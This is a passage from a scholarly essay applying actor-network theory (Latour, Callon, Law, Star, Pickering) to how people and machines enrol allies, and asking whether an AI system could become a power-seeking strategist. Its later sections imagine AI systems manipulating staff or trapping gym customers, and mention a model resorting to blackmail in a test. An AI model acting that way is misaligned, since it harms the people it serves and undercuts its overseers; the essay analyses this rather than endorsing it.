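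These are anecdotes and thought experiments. Latour did not count how many visitors shut the door before and after the closer was installed, and he chose cases in which the designers' purpose was easy to state. The examples show how delegation can hold an alliance together, and that it can fail wherever someone has both a reason and the means to defeat the device, such as a screwdriver for a seat-belt sensor. According to the labels on Latour's photocopier, anyone could add paper, but users had to go to the secretary for toner and were barred from the high-voltage parts. A firm that wanted its device to last would try to put the off switch among the parts users are barred from.

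### Struggle or settlement

The American philosopher Graham Harman divides Latour's political thought into three phases. Heaney's summary in *Graham Harman, 'Bruno Latour'* describes the early Latour as a theorist of struggle, close to Machiavelli and Hobbes. For this Latour, an appeal to truth or justice achieves nothing unless enough allies support it. Harman thinks this Latour was too fond of the idea that politics has no outside standards.

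Spinuzzi defends the comparison with Machiavelli. He observes that people who attack actor-network theory usually call it Machiavellian, meaning that it is about manipulation. He reads *The Prince* as mainly about settlements that last because they satisfy as many parties as possible. On this reading, rulers and citizens both have to form alliances in a treacherous world, and Machiavelli was trying to help them survive it.

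In *The Prince*, Machiavelli did not separate settlement from manipulation. He admired the way Cesare Borgia pacified the Romagna. Borgia gave a cruel deputy, Remirro de Orco, full powers to restore order. Once people hated the deputy, Borgia had him cut in two and left in the square at Cesena. Machiavelli says the people were both satisfied and stunned. The settlement was real, though Borgia achieved it by a trick. Elsewhere Machiavelli advises a wise prince to arrange matters so that his citizens always need him, because then they will always be loyal. Such an arrangement could last a very long time, and most of the people in it might be content.

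So a settlement's durability is poor evidence of whether people were free to refuse it. This is a problem for Latour's hope of controlling technology democratically. If designers can settle a political question by choosing the width of a tunnel, then citizens who debate only the "social effects" of a finished machine are debating too late. They would need a say while the drawings could still change, and Latour's redefinition of politics would give them grounds to demand one. But the well-being of an assembly is a vague aim when its members want different things. In the seat-belt case, the driver's comfort conflicted with the driver's survival. If success means having the most allies, a citizen who lost can say she was outnumbered, but she needs another standard to say the decision was wrong.

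In his middle phase Latour proposed a procedure he called a parliament of things. According to Heaney, two of its powers are to detect the people and things that the present arrangement leaves out and to decide how they should rank beside those already included. At La Villette, someone exercising the first power would have asked about grandmothers and furniture removers before buying the door-closer. Callon later made a related proposal with Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe in *Agir dans un monde incertain*, which the review *Du métro parisien au TGV Sud-Est* describes as a plea for a "dialogic" democracy that would enrich representative democracy. Both proposals help with the problem of timing, but they can do little about a designer who doesn't want to be asked.

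### Who the prince is

In all these cases the strategist is a person or an organisation, such as a city council, a firm of car makers or the blacksmiths of Berlin, and the machines are the strategist's allies. Applied unchanged to AI, Latour's argument is therefore about companies and governments that become stronger by using AI systems, which play the role of the door-closer. It supports the fear that someone could take power with an obedient machine, but doesn't directly support the fear that the machine could take power for itself.

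Latour scorned the idea that machines escape their makers. He called the autonomous thrust of technology a worn-out commonplace, invented by moralists who had never noticed how many people it takes to keep a machine going. That is a fair reply to anyone who imagines an AI system running without electricians. But it proves less than he wanted, because princes also depend on many people and still rule them. Borgia, for example, could not have held the Romagna without cooks.

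Latour also allowed, in principle, that a machine could be the strategist. In a note to the same paper he asks who decides which roles go to people and which to things, and one answer he allows is "an automated machine". In another note he distinguishes who is allied with whom from whose leadership people recognise. A mechanical spit in the kitchen of an old hospital in Beaune illustrates the difference. Beside it, a small figure called le Petit Bertrand turns a little handle and moves his head from side to side. As a child, Latour liked to believe that the figure did the work, but a heavy stone, which the cook had wound up beforehand, turned the meat.

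A chatbot with a name and a friendly manner could be a Petit Bertrand, getting the credit or blame for what its company has arranged. People could also make the opposite mistake and think that a minister who reads out a system's recommendations every morning is the one in control.

The seat belt example suggests a way to tell whether a machine is a strategist. When the mechanic disconnected the sensor, the car did not respond. The engineers found out, thought of another design and persuaded a manufacturer to build it, and this response made them the strategists. To take their place, a machine would have to detect that people had defeated its program and find another way to carry it out. It would also need a choice of means. Latour regards moving between words, signs and solid objects as the essence of an engineer's job, and a machine confined to one of them would be easy to bypass.

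Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draw up its rotas, and one ward ignores them. If the vendor's programmers respond with an update, the vendor is the strategist. Suppose instead that the system itself writes to the ward's senior nurse, offers better shifts to nurses who follow the rota, and then gets the payroll form changed so that only shifts on the rota earn overtime. It has done everything the seat-belt engineers did. But it is still only the managers' minister if it did all this because they told it to fill the shifts, and would stop if they asked.

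To become the prince, the system would have to keep operating against the managers' wishes, or steer the hospital towards something they had not chosen. This seems to require intentions of a kind that a machine may or may not be able to have, which is a separate question. Machiavelli judged a minister by whether he thought more about himself than about his prince. His remedy was to give the minister so much wealth and honour that he would not want more. This would work poorly on a power-seeking AI system, because it could always use more.

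## Case studies of enrollment that worked and failed

Callon set out the four moments of translation in a study of three marine biologists who tried in the 1970s to restock St Brieuc Bay, on the north coast of Brittany, with scallops. The biologists needed help from the local fishermen, from other scientists and, in Callon's telling, from the scallops. Callon had all the project's articles, reports and minutes, and he interviewed about twenty of its leading participants, which makes his study better evidence than Latour's stories about doors and seat belts.

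### Three biologists and one question

French boats had fished for scallops on a large scale for only about twenty years. Demand peaked at Christmas, despite very high prices. At Brest, further west, year-round dredging, starfish and a run of cold winters had almost wiped out the stock. The stock at St Brieuc was falling more slowly because there were fewer predators and the fishermen stayed ashore for half the year. The scallops there lose their coral, the orange roe, in spring and summer, and the fishermen believed that customers wanted it.

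In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met at Brest to discuss farming scallops. Three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for marine research, had visited Japan, where growers hung collectors in the sea. Scallop larvae anchored themselves to the collectors and grew there, out of reach of predators. The growers then sowed the young scallops on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. But the Japanese scallop was a different species, and nobody knew whether the larvae of the Breton species, *Pecten maximus*, anchored themselves to anything. Biologists had paid the animal little attention, and the fishermen had only seen adults in their dredges.

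The researchers turned this gap in knowledge into everybody's problem, which Callon calls problematization. Their reports described fishermen who were greedy in the short run but wanted a fishery in the long run, colleagues who wanted knowledge, and scallops that needed shelter to survive. Each of these goals depended on first finding out whether *Pecten maximus* anchors, which the three researchers offered to do. Callon observes that the researchers described the fishermen only roughly, as copies of one average fisherman, and didn't ask whether they formed a united group.

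Callon pictures the next moment, interessement, as a triangle in which A interests B by weakening B's links with C, who might also want B. The researchers did this physically with the larvae, by mooring lines in the bay and hanging fine-meshed bags along them, with material inside for the larvae to hold on to. Water and larvae could drift in, but the young scallops couldn't get out, and starfish and dredges couldn't reach them. The researchers tried to persuade the fishermen's representatives with meetings, the Japanese results and graphs of the falling stock, and their colleagues with a literature review that showed how little anyone knew.

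Getting the larvae to settle, which enrollment required, took the most work. Four of the six lines worked properly. More larvae settled in the inner bay, where the tidal currents are weakest, and within five metres of the seabed. They grew more slowly on straw, broom or vegetable horsehair, which packed down and kept water from flowing through. They also let go when the lines moved or the collectors rubbed together. Callon describes the search for the right places, depths and materials as a negotiation with the scallops. He says in a note that readers should not take such phrases as giving scallops human motives, though critics still complain that his scallops speak only through the scientists.

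The colleagues were easier to enroll. They accepted that the larvae anchored, even though the number never reached Japanese levels, on condition that the researchers acknowledged earlier work that had partly predicted it. The fishermen's delegates watched with some amusement and were ready to accept whatever the specialists concluded.

Mobilization came when these few individuals came to speak for many others. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay. The researchers had taken the collectors to their laboratory in Brest and counted the larvae in front of colleagues. Callon compares this to an election, in which officials open ballot boxes in front of witnesses. The researchers turned the count into tables and curves, which they could easily present at a meeting. The fishermen had held an actual election to choose their delegates. In November 1974, in an amphitheatre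 at the Oceanographic Centre of Brest, the three researchers spoke for the scallops, the fishermen and their fellow specialists, and nobody contradicted them.

### Empty collectors and a Christmas raid

In later years the researchers put out their collectors again, but these stayed empty. The researchers blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. Another possibility is that the first larvae had settled by accident.

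Meanwhile, the scallops that had grown from those first larvae lay on the floor of the bay, protected by a concrete belt. The fishermen's delegates had backed the long-term plan to restock the bay, but one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen took the scallops. Other scientists, the laboratory's director and the organisations that had agreed to pay for the project began to doubt it.

Callon calls both events dissidence, and in both the many did not behave as their few representatives had. But the shared term hides the fact that the researchers were wrong about the larvae, whereas the fishermen ignored a commitment that other people had made on their behalf. A scientist can correct the first kind of mistake by sampling over more seasons. Preventing a second raid would have required a way to bind the fishermen, such as a penalty or a share in the later harvest. The researchers responded to the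 larvae by redesigning the collectors, and to the fishermen by starting a large campaign to educate them and get them to choose other representatives.

Callon attributes the raid to temptation, but his triangle suggests a better explanation. The graphs did not separate the fishermen from the Christmas market the way the mesh bags separated the larvae from the starfish. A fisherman who stayed home that night could also expect others to take the scallops anyway, so he would have lost money without saving the stock. Economists call this a commons problem, and it can arise even when everyone sincerely wants the stock to recover.

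The collapse also shows that the four moments are a poor measure of power. An observer using Callon's terms in November 1974 would have found all four complete, but could not have predicted from them whether the alliance would last two years or eighty.

The fishery itself survived. Callon reports that ten years after the Brest conference there was certified knowledge about the scallops, a community of specialists to study them, and an organised group of fishermen with privileges to protect. By 1984 the fishermen were clearing roughly £25,000 a year from fishing five hours a week for half the year. Callon credits the alliances he describes, but such short hours suggest strict limits on fishing, which could have protected the stock even if no larvae had entered the collectors. The evidence in his article isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

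### Diesel and his engine

In *Science in Action*, Latour describes a dilemma facing anyone with a new machine or scientific claim. Inventors need other people to build, buy and use what they have invented, but those people will change it to suit themselves. So an inventor has to recruit people while keeping their behaviour predictable, which gets harder with each recruit. Latour describes several ways to do both, which differ in how much the inventor has to give up.

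The easiest way to enroll people is to offer them something they already want. When Louis Pasteur's vaccine protected a few hens from fowl cholera, health officers, vets and farmers were so eager that they took it as the beginning of the end for all infectious disease. Pasteur gained their support but had little control over what they claimed for his work. Asking people to drop their own goals and adopt the inventor's rarely works, unless something has blocked their usual route to those goals.

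An inventor can also offer people a detour. Steel battleships disturbed their own magnetic compasses, and the American inventor Elmer Sperry told the navy that it could steer straight again if it first invested in his unfinished gyrocompass. Such an offer works only while the detour seems short, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as short.

A bolder method is to change what people want, so that they no longer notice a detour. American generals told the physicist Leo Szilard that new weapons took a generation to develop, so an atomic bomb would be no help to them. Szilard asked how they would win if Germany got the bomb first. George Eastman found that only a few well-equipped amateurs would buy his photographic plates, so he set out to turn everyone aged six to ninety-six into an amateur photographer who needed his film.

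In Latour's scheme, all these methods help make the inventor indispensable. The inventor can then stop persuading people, because they can't get what they want without coming to the inventor.

Rudolf Diesel's attempt at enrollment failed. In the early 1890s he patented an engine based on Sadi Carnot's thermodynamic principles, in which fuel would ignite without a rise in temperature. Steam engines were very inefficient, so the German engineering firm MAN lent him workshops and engineers, expecting to return to its ordinary business within a few years with a better engine to sell.

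Diesel had assumed that any fuel would ignite if the pressure was high enough. In the workshop, only kerosene ignited, and not reliably. Ignition needed the right mixture of fuel and air, so he added compressed air, which required powerful pumps and sturdier valves. These made the engine too big and expensive for the small workshops he had hoped to sell to. Diesel had to give up part of his market to keep kerosene as an ally, as Latour would put it.

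Diesel presented his engine to the public in June 1897 and sold licences with a money-back guarantee. The engines stalled and broke, the buyers asked for refunds, and he went bankrupt and had a nervous breakdown. A few MAN engineers carried on without him. They ran one engine in a match factory during the day and overhauled it every night. By about 1908, when Diesel's patent expired, MAN was selling an engine that customers could treat as a black box.

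At a meeting of German naval architects in 1912, Diesel said that others had merely developed his engine. Several colleagues replied that the engine on the market had little to do with his patent and that hundreds of engineers deserved most of the credit. Latour uses the dispute to separate recruiting everyone who makes a machine work from the later argument over who was responsible, which people tend to confuse. He compares Diesel to Napoleon at Borodino, where half a million people were fighting, fleeing and misunderstanding orders, yet everyone agreed afterwards that Napoleon had won.

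Diesel's engine became indispensable to many people without making Diesel himself indispensable. So to tell whether an AI system is gaining power, an investigator needs to know both how many people depend on its work and whether that dependence gives the system any control over what they do next.

The Bell telephone company came closer to being indispensable. Early telephone lines carried a voice only a few kilometres before it became too garbled to understand, and the mechanical repeaters that boosted the signal were costly and unreliable. Small companies thrived in the parts of the United States that Bell couldn't reach. One of Bell's directors, Frank Jewett, had studied under the physicist Robert Millikan, an expert on electrons. Bell hired some of Millikan's best students and gave them a laboratory, where one of them made a working electronic repeater. With repeaters at only six places,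 Bell ran a line 5,500 kilometres across the continent. Anyone who wanted to telephone the other coast now had to go through Bell, and a rival could not compete without paying for its own physics laboratory.

### The Portuguese route to India

Diesel lost control of his engine when it left Augsburg. Portugal's rulers had the same difficulty controlling ships that would be away for more than a year. Law (1986), in *On the Methods of Long Distance Control*, argues that a few people in Lisbon could influence events on the other side of the world by sending out things and people that could travel, keep their shape, act on what they met, and come back.

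The Portuguese carrack was a large cargo vessel with towers at both ends, from which its crew could fire on anyone who climbed aboard. It carried enough supplies to sail thousands of miles from land. Its large square sails drove it before the wind, and small triangular ones helped it sail across the wind. Triangular sails took many hands to work, so keeping them small also kept the crew small. One historian whom Law cites estimates that an older Mediterranean ship had a crew of about fifty, while a comparable square-rigged Atlantic ship had twenty men and twelve apprentices. A ship with a smaller crew needed fewer stops, which mattered because Mozambique, a common port of call, was notorious for the number of Portuguese sailors who died there.

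A strong ship was of little use if it got lost. Mediterranean sailors steered by compass and chart, and checked their position against landmarks. In the murky shallows of northern Europe, sailors also lowered a weighted line to measure the depth and learn what the seabed was made of. Neither method worked in the deep Atlantic, where a ship might miss a small island by a few leagues.

In 1484 King John II appointed a commission to find a way to navigate outside European waters. Its members included the royal physician, a former professor of astrology, a geographer from Nuremberg, and José Vizinho, a Jewish doctor who had studied under the astronomer Abraham Zacuto. They told pilots to sail north or south until they reached the latitude of their destination, then turn east or west until they arrived.

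To find the latitude, a pilot measured the height of the noon sun and looked up its declination, which is how far north or south of the equator the sun stands on that day. If the sun was north of the equator and the pilot's shadow fell to the north, the rule was:

latitude = 90° − height of the sun + declination

If the sun stood 70 degrees above the horizon, it was 20 degrees from the point overhead, and if the table gave a declination of 15 degrees, the ship was at 35 degrees north. The 20 degrees would be the ship's latitude if the sun were directly over the equator, and adding the declination corrects for the sun being north of it. Other combinations of season, hemisphere and shadow required different sums, and a pilot had to learn eight such rules.

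The commission gave pilots tables that condensed generations of observations, so they didn't have to understand astronomy themselves. As Law puts it, each ship carried a kind of surrogate astronomer. The commission also stripped the astrolabe, which astrologers used to cast horoscopes, down to the parts that measured height. Makers later turned it from a solid disc into an open ring, which caught less wind on deck. From about 1500 the Portuguese also trained their pilots systematically. Law sums up the method as documents, devices and drilled people.

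Each of the three depended on the others. An untrained sailor would have misread the tables, and a pilot without an astrolabe would have had no measurement to look up in them. A gunner was powerful only on a ship with a cannon, and Law remarks that the same man was pathetically weak when shipwrecked on a beach. With all of this in place, the fleet left Lisbon each spring, reached India in about September, and was usually back the following summer. The service worked well for more than eighty years.

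An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy exactly, a device that turns questions into answers, and, in a sense, a trained pilot. Someone who controlled many copies would have much less trouble keeping them uniform than the Portuguese had with their sailors, though the copies would also all have the same faults.

Law exaggerates Lisbon's control when he writes that the periphery had to respond mechanically to the centre. He says in a note that the Portuguese settled strategy at home but left tactics to commanders on the spot, since no message could arrive in time. Delegating those decisions helped Lisbon achieve its aims.

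### What case studies can establish

A case study can show that something is possible, and how. Law's account of the commission of 1484 shows how a printed table could help a king rule a distant port, tracing each step from Zacuto's calculations to a pilot's sum on deck. Case studies can also show where a plan went wrong. Diesel's plan for a cheap engine ran into trouble over the kerosene, and the biologists' plan failed both at the collectors and in the link between the fishermen and their delegates.

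Case studies can also establish the order of events if the records are good enough. The records on the Portuguese are incomplete. Most of the historians Law cites date the commission's rules to before the great voyages, but one, Pierre Chaunu, thinks they came later. If Chaunu is right, the rules might still help explain eighty years of regular sailings, but they can't explain how the Portuguese first reached India.

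We can't learn from these studies how often enrollment succeeds. Callon's account of St Brieuc would read the same whether one such scheme in ten lasted or nine in ten did. Latour chose an engine that now has its inventor's name, and Law chose a trade route that changed history. Inventors who used the same methods as Diesel but left no engine behind are harder to find, and without comparing him to them, we can't tell whether his methods improved his chances.

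Prediction is even harder. Callon asks who could have guessed at the start that the anchoring of scallops would affect the fishermen, and answers that such connections become visible and plausible only after the event. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to get a warning about AI, because a description available only after the event comes too late.

It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. If the collectors in St Brieuc Bay had filled up every year, the fishermen might have left the protected scallops alone or raided them sooner, and there was no second bay to compare. Law considers a historian's view that Portuguese seamanship declined because the training of pilots became lax. The decline is not good evidence that the training mattered, because Dutch and English raiders also began attacking the ships in the later years of the route, and either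 lax training or the raids might have done the damage alone.

Law calls it a testable hypothesis that documents, devices and drilled people are the usual means of control at a distance, and says there may be others. To test it, researchers would have to study more empires, including some that failed. Grier (2018) examined long-distance control by the English East India Company in *Navigation, Commercial Exchange and the Problem of Long-Distance Control*. A few dozen such studies, with cases chosen regardless of whether control succeeded, would give a much better idea of which methods work.

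### Onions at McDonald's

In an essay in *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), a collection edited by Law, the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star objected to the point of view from which Latour and Callon told their stories. In her view, Latour's Pasteur resembles a company executive who presents himself differently to farmers, statisticians and health officials, and gets credit for the work of secretaries, wives and laboratory technicians. She wrote that sociologists knew how to describe translation from the scientist's position, but knew much less about how it looked to the technician, and even less about how it looked to the janitor.

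Star's main example was her allergy to onions. At a McDonald's she asked for a hamburger without onions and waited forty-five minutes, while the staff quickly served everyone around her. Some months later, at another branch, she waited half an hour. The next time she went to a fast-food restaurant, she ordered what everyone else ordered, picked up an extra plastic knife and scraped the onions off.

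That knife is hard to fit into the four moments, because Star neither accepted the role of an ordinary customer nor refused it. She bought the hamburger, which would have counted as a successful enrollment in the company's sales figures, and did the extra work herself without anyone noticing. She argued that a standard network is stable only for some people, and that part of its stability often depends on private effort by those it doesn't fit. If enough people share a difficulty, the company may respond, as McDonald's did when it added salad bars for dieters, but people allergic to onions are too few to matter to it.

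The same thing could easily happen in an office that adopts an AI system. If a clerk stays late every Thursday to correct the system's letters, the managers will see only the corrected letters and may conclude that they can do without the clerk. An investigator who studied only the system and the managers would also overestimate how well the system works.

Star also criticised Latour's remark that an automatic door-closer does its job well if one puts aside maintenance and the few groups it discriminates against. She replied that there was every reason not to put them aside, and that she would rather begin by asking who benefits.

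Star's examples don't support her claim that every enrollment destroys the world of those it leaves out. Her own case is milder, and she acknowledged that people often join only partly. She also counted herbal medicine and acupuncture among the knowledge that Pasteur's success pushed aside. Some of what doctors abandoned may have been valuable, but some of it didn't work, and a sociologist can't tell which by asking only who lost.

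### Histories without a prince

Star wanted to hear from people whom the strategist overlooks. Schuster (1989), in *Bruno's (No History Required) Tour of the Past*, doubted that there was always a strategist to follow. He argued that Latour's picture of science as a contest for allies works only if everyone involved can see who has the most allies and which facts are hard. If one scientist shows another a graph, the second may judge it by different standards and remain unconvinced. If they share standards, they must have learned them through a common education or profession. Either way, a historian has to study what people believed and where they learned it, which Schuster thought Latour had left out.

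The objection applies to St Brieuc as well. About a hundred larvae were enough to persuade Callon's marine biologists, who asked only for acknowledgement of earlier work. Statisticians or bankers might have wanted several more seasons of data. To explain why the biologists didn't, Callon would have needed to describe what biologists at the time counted as a good result.

Schuster gives examples of facts and machines that spread without anyone directing them. Galileo campaigned at the Vatican for the Copernican view that the earth moves round the sun, and the Church condemned it in 1616. But his books also reached younger readers he had never planned to enlist, such as Descartes and Hobbes, and their conversion mattered more in the long run. The water mill had no single champion. Latour had used Marc Bloch's history of it to show a prince calling in the militia, the king and the Church to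 make peasants give up grinding corn by hand. Schuster went back to Bloch and found a much slower process. People in antiquity invented the mill but made little use of it while human labour was plentiful. It spread in the Middle Ages, when labour was scarcer and local lords had legal rights to make their tenants use their mills. Some peasants were still resisting in the eighteenth century.

No lord planned the spread of mills across Europe, though Latour could rightly answer that each lord who forced his tenants to use the mill was a small prince. Callon's article also describes an arrangement that nobody designed, in the pages before the three researchers appear. The scallops of St Brieuc outlasted those of Brest because there were fewer predators and because customers liked scallops with coral, which kept the boats in port for half the year. This did more for the stock than the first collectors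 did. People could come to depend on AI in a similar way, through thousands of separate purchases with no strategist behind them.

Schuster is less fair when he says that Latour's heroes see everything clearly. Diesel was wrong about the fuel, and in 1897 he wrongly thought his engine was complete. These writers' best-known case also contradicts the complaint that they follow only winners. Callon says in his abstract that the translation he describes may fail, and it does.

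But a study of a failed strategist can still be told entirely from the strategist's point of view. Callon says he included only actors whom the three researchers had brought in themselves. As a result, he first presents the fishermen as copies of an average fisherman and later as a "horde" that could not resist temptation. None of them explains why he went out that Christmas Eve. Some may have had debts to pay, and others may never have heard what their delegates had agreed to. If Callon had started with the fishermen, he might have found that many of them had never been enrolled.

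## Whether a machine can be the one that enrolls

In Callon's account of St Brieuc Bay, the scallop larvae, like the fishermen, can accept or refuse a role. But the three biologists do all the enrolling, as Portugal's kings and Bell's directors do in the other cases. The rule of generalized symmetry doesn't reserve enrolling for people. If humans and things can change places in a description, a machine could recruit people. In the early 1990s, long before a machine could write a persuasive letter, sociologists of science argued over whether such symmetry was more than a way of speaking.

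### A dispute over scallops

Callon stated the rule of generalized symmetry in 1986 alongside two others. *Agnosticism* means staying impartial between the parties to a controversy, and *free association* means giving up any distinction between the natural and the social drawn in advance. Generalized symmetry extended an idea of the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor, who wanted sociologists to explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause. A sociologist who credits true beliefs to nature and false ones to society has already sided with the winners. Callon thought that crediting all action to people prejudges the matter in a similar way.

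This is a good argument about where to start, because a researcher who assumes that only people act won't notice when something else makes the difference. But a rule about where to start can't settle what the researcher will find. By 2005 Latour was saying much the same. He denied that the approach had ever set up some "absurd" symmetry between humans and nonhumans, and said he had mostly dropped the word "symmetry" because readers kept misunderstanding it. He also cited psychologists who had found that two-month-old babies can tell intentional movements from unintentional ones, though he added that a difference is not a divide. The rule therefore leaves open whether a machine can have aims.

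Collins and Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, attacked the rule on different grounds. They thought sociologists of science had been competing to hold the most daring position, like children daring one another to run across a road in front of cars. Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, restates their objection as a dilemma in which sociologists can include nonhumans in their accounts only through human experts. They can study how scientists produce statements about scallops, or they can try to describe what the scallops themselves do, but then they have to defer to marine biologists, who have the instruments and the training.

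Callon's paper is vulnerable to this. He knew from the biologists' reports that larvae let go when the collectors rubbed together. When he described the scallops as negotiating, he was restating their findings in livelier language.

Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied that their programme was the only way out of the quandary Collins and Yearley had put themselves in. (Collins then worked at the University of Bath.) Pickering reads the reply as relying on semiotics, the study of signs. In a series of laboratory reports, a hormone may appear first as a suspected impurity, then as a real substance, then as somebody's mistake. An analyst can follow these changes without deciding beforehand what is real and what scientists have made up, and can follow people through the texts in the same way.

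Pickering calls the reply clever, but also a kind of retreat. Actor-network theory had attracted him because it dealt with instruments and machines that do things, and here its founders were going back to texts about them. I think he is right, since a steering wheel that comes off in the driver's hands affects the driver whether or not anyone writes a report.

Collins and Yearley's objection takes a different form when the nonhuman is a chatbot. Unlike a scallop, a chatbot can describe its aims in fluent English, but its answer may only be a pastiche of what people have written about machines. A sociologist would need the training records, the logs and the tools for examining the model's internal workings to check the answer, and the company that built the model controls most of these. For example, the public knows that one of Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail in a test because Anthropic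 published the result. The company also has a commercial interest in the model, unlike the biologists who spoke for the scallops, who weren't selling them.

Collins has since turned to language models himself. *Large language models and scientific discourse*, which he wrote with Thorne, compares how these models gather data with how scientists build knowledge, using the case of physicists who decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. Collins argues that human intelligence is collective and belongs to societies, not individuals. This brings him close to his old opponents Callon and Law, who also denied that the laboratory director Andrew carried his abilities around inside him. Unlike Collins, though, they would count Andrew's fax machine as part of the collective.

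### Resistance in a bubble chamber

Pickering worked out a position between the two camps through the history of a physics instrument. In the early 1950s physicists wanted more data on what they called strange particles. These rarely turned up in the cloud chamber, a tank of vapour in which droplets form along the path of a charged particle. The number of events rises in proportion to the mass of the target, so Donald Glaser, who was starting out at the University of Michigan, looked for something denser than vapour. He tried several liquids and solids without getting any tracks. In 1952 he built a prototype about an inch across, filled with superheated liquid. When he released the pressure, bubbles formed along the particles' paths.

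Glaser wanted to use this bubble chamber on cosmic rays, which arrive at random. He wired it to a detector that would trigger it when a ray passed, but no tracks appeared. He tried one arrangement after another, including one that responded to the plink of the liquid starting to boil. Eventually he concluded that the tracks vanished before the chamber had time to expand. He gave up on cosmic rays and turned to particle accelerators, where the particles arrive on schedule. He built a larger chamber for them, filled with liquid xenon, but it also showed no tracks until colleagues at Los Alamos suggested adding ethylene.

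Pickering calls each of these failures a *resistance*, meaning an obstacle to a goal, and each of Glaser's responses an *accommodation*. He calls the whole process the *mangle*, after the old device for squeezing water out of washing. The liquids did things Glaser neither intended nor foresaw, so Pickering is willing to say they had agency.

This gives Pickering an answer to Collins and Yearley. While Glaser was at work, nobody knew what the next chamber would do, so there was no expert knowledge for a sociologist to defer to. Glaser also had the wrong theory of how the bubbles formed, and physicists didn't replace it until 1958, about two years after the xenon chamber came into use. The chamber therefore contributed something that didn't depend on its inventor's account. Collins and Yearley could reply that Pickering knows about the missing tracks only because physicists mentioned them.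 But historians know about Napoleon only through witnesses, and they still attribute his actions to him rather than to the witnesses.

Pickering disagreed with Callon and Latour about goals. People, he wrote, "construct goals that refer to presently nonexistent future states" and then try to bring those states about. He saw no reason to suppose that DNA or televisions did this. A historian has to mention Glaser's goals to explain why he switched to xenon, but doesn't need to attribute any goals to the xenon. Pickering knew of one attempt to attribute intentions to a cat flap, which he found brave and amusing but not very persuasive.

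Pickering didn't think that human goals were fixed, however. Glaser modelled his first goal on the cloud chambers he had used as a student. He also wanted to go on working in peace, away from the large teams around the big accelerators. Between 1950 and 1952 he worked with one graduate student and $2,000 from his university. The xenon chamber required about $25,000 in salaries and roughly the same again for equipment, while Luis Alvarez's rival project at Berkeley eventually received $2.5 million. Glaser joined the Berkeley team in 1960 but soon left physics for molecular biology, largely because he disliked working in the team. His materials had changed what he could reasonably aim at, as Callon and Latour would expect, but Pickering's point is that Glaser had aims to revise in the first place.

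In a footnote, Pickering applies this to enrollment, remarking that Latour's methods for winning people over seem to make sense only when one agent with intentions acts on another. Elmer Sperry could offer the navy a detour because he knew what the navy wanted and could picture its ships steering by his unfinished gyrocompass. On this view, things can be dissidents, as when xenon spoils a plan or scallops fail to attach to a collector, but they can't enroll anyone because they can't tell people what their problem is.

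Callon and Law reply that strategy belongs to an arrangement of people and equipment. In their thought experiment, Andrew gets his fax machine back and calls an urgent meeting because a table of figures shows that his staff are spending too little time on an important project. The figures come from a booking system in which scientists fill in forms and administrators check and code them. Without the system, Andrew would not have known that there was anything to decide. Callon and Law liken such an arrangement to a cybernetic loop, which gathers information about itself and uses it to correct its course.

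That description of strategy doesn't require a human at any particular point in the loop, so a machine could be a strategist. But it is too broad, because it would also include a thermostat, which corrects its course but cannot decide that the house would be better off with thicker curtains.

### The gun and the citizen

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour approached the same problem through the American argument over firearms. One side blames the weapon, which it says can turn a decent citizen into a murderer. The other blames whoever fires it and says the gun only lets a murderer kill faster. Latour admits that he has caricatured both views.

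Latour then imagines an angry citizen who wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, and who picks up a gun. The citizen may stick to the original aim, in which case the gun is just a tool. Or the gun's design may determine what happens, and the citizen does little more than fire it. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new aim appears that matches neither of the others. For example, the citizen wanted only to injure someone but, with a gun in hand, wants to kill. The new aim belongs to a combined actor, the citizen-gun. Latour concludes that everyone and everything involved must share responsibility. He also argues that purposes belong to institutions, not to objects or humans by themselves. In his example, it is the US Air Force that flies, not its B-52s.

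Suppose a gym chain's manager asks an AI system to reduce the number of members who leave. The system can edit the website, so it tests different versions and finds that the fewest members leave when the cancellation form takes eleven clicks to reach. Within a month the chain is trapping its customers, which the manager never asked for and the system didn't initially plan. If a newspaper reported that the AI wanted to trap them, Latour would object, with some justice, that this leaves out the manager, who looked only at the number of departures and never asked why it was falling.

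We can test which part of a combination, such as a person and a gun, supplies the aim by changing the parts. If the citizen puts down the gun and sets off for the enemy's house with a kitchen knife, most of the aim was the citizen's. If a thousand other people were given the same gun, most would leave it in a drawer. There may well be more deaths among them than without guns, so a gun isn't neutral. But it raises the risk of killing roughly as ice raises the risk of broken wrists, while supplying little or none of the aim.

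In 1890 William James described what a gun lacks, which is the ability to look for another way to a goal when the first is blocked. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if someone puts a card in the way, they press against the card and stay there, whereas Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, looks for a way over it. A gun with a lock on its trigger stays blocked, as the filings do.

AI systems are easier to test in this way than citizens, because engineers can copy one model into a thousand settings with different users, tools and instructions. If the model hides the cancellation form only when a manager rewards it for keeping departures low, the aim comes mainly from the arrangement. If it makes leaving difficult whatever people have asked it to do, and finds another method whenever someone blocks the first, "the AI wanted to keep them" is a reasonable summary. Researchers can also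 hold the setting constant and swap the model. An investigator would learn more from these tests than from the word "citizen-gun", though the results may not divide neatly between model and setting, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

### Power-seeking without a planner

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article published online in June in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, brings the language of AI risk into actor-network theory. Latour listed things that nonhumans might do besides simply causing events, such as allowing, encouraging, influencing, blocking and forbidding them. The article adds seeking power to the list. It aims to separate the idea of power-seeking from predictions of catastrophe, which it compares to religious prophecy, and apply it to ordinary chatbots.

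Power here has its dictionary meaning of the ability to act or to affect something strongly, and of control or authority over others. Power-seeking is a nonhuman actor's propensity "to extend in the future its current program of action" in ways that would give it more of that ability or control than it has now. The actor may do this alone or together with other actors, human or not. The propensity can vary, and that future may never come about.

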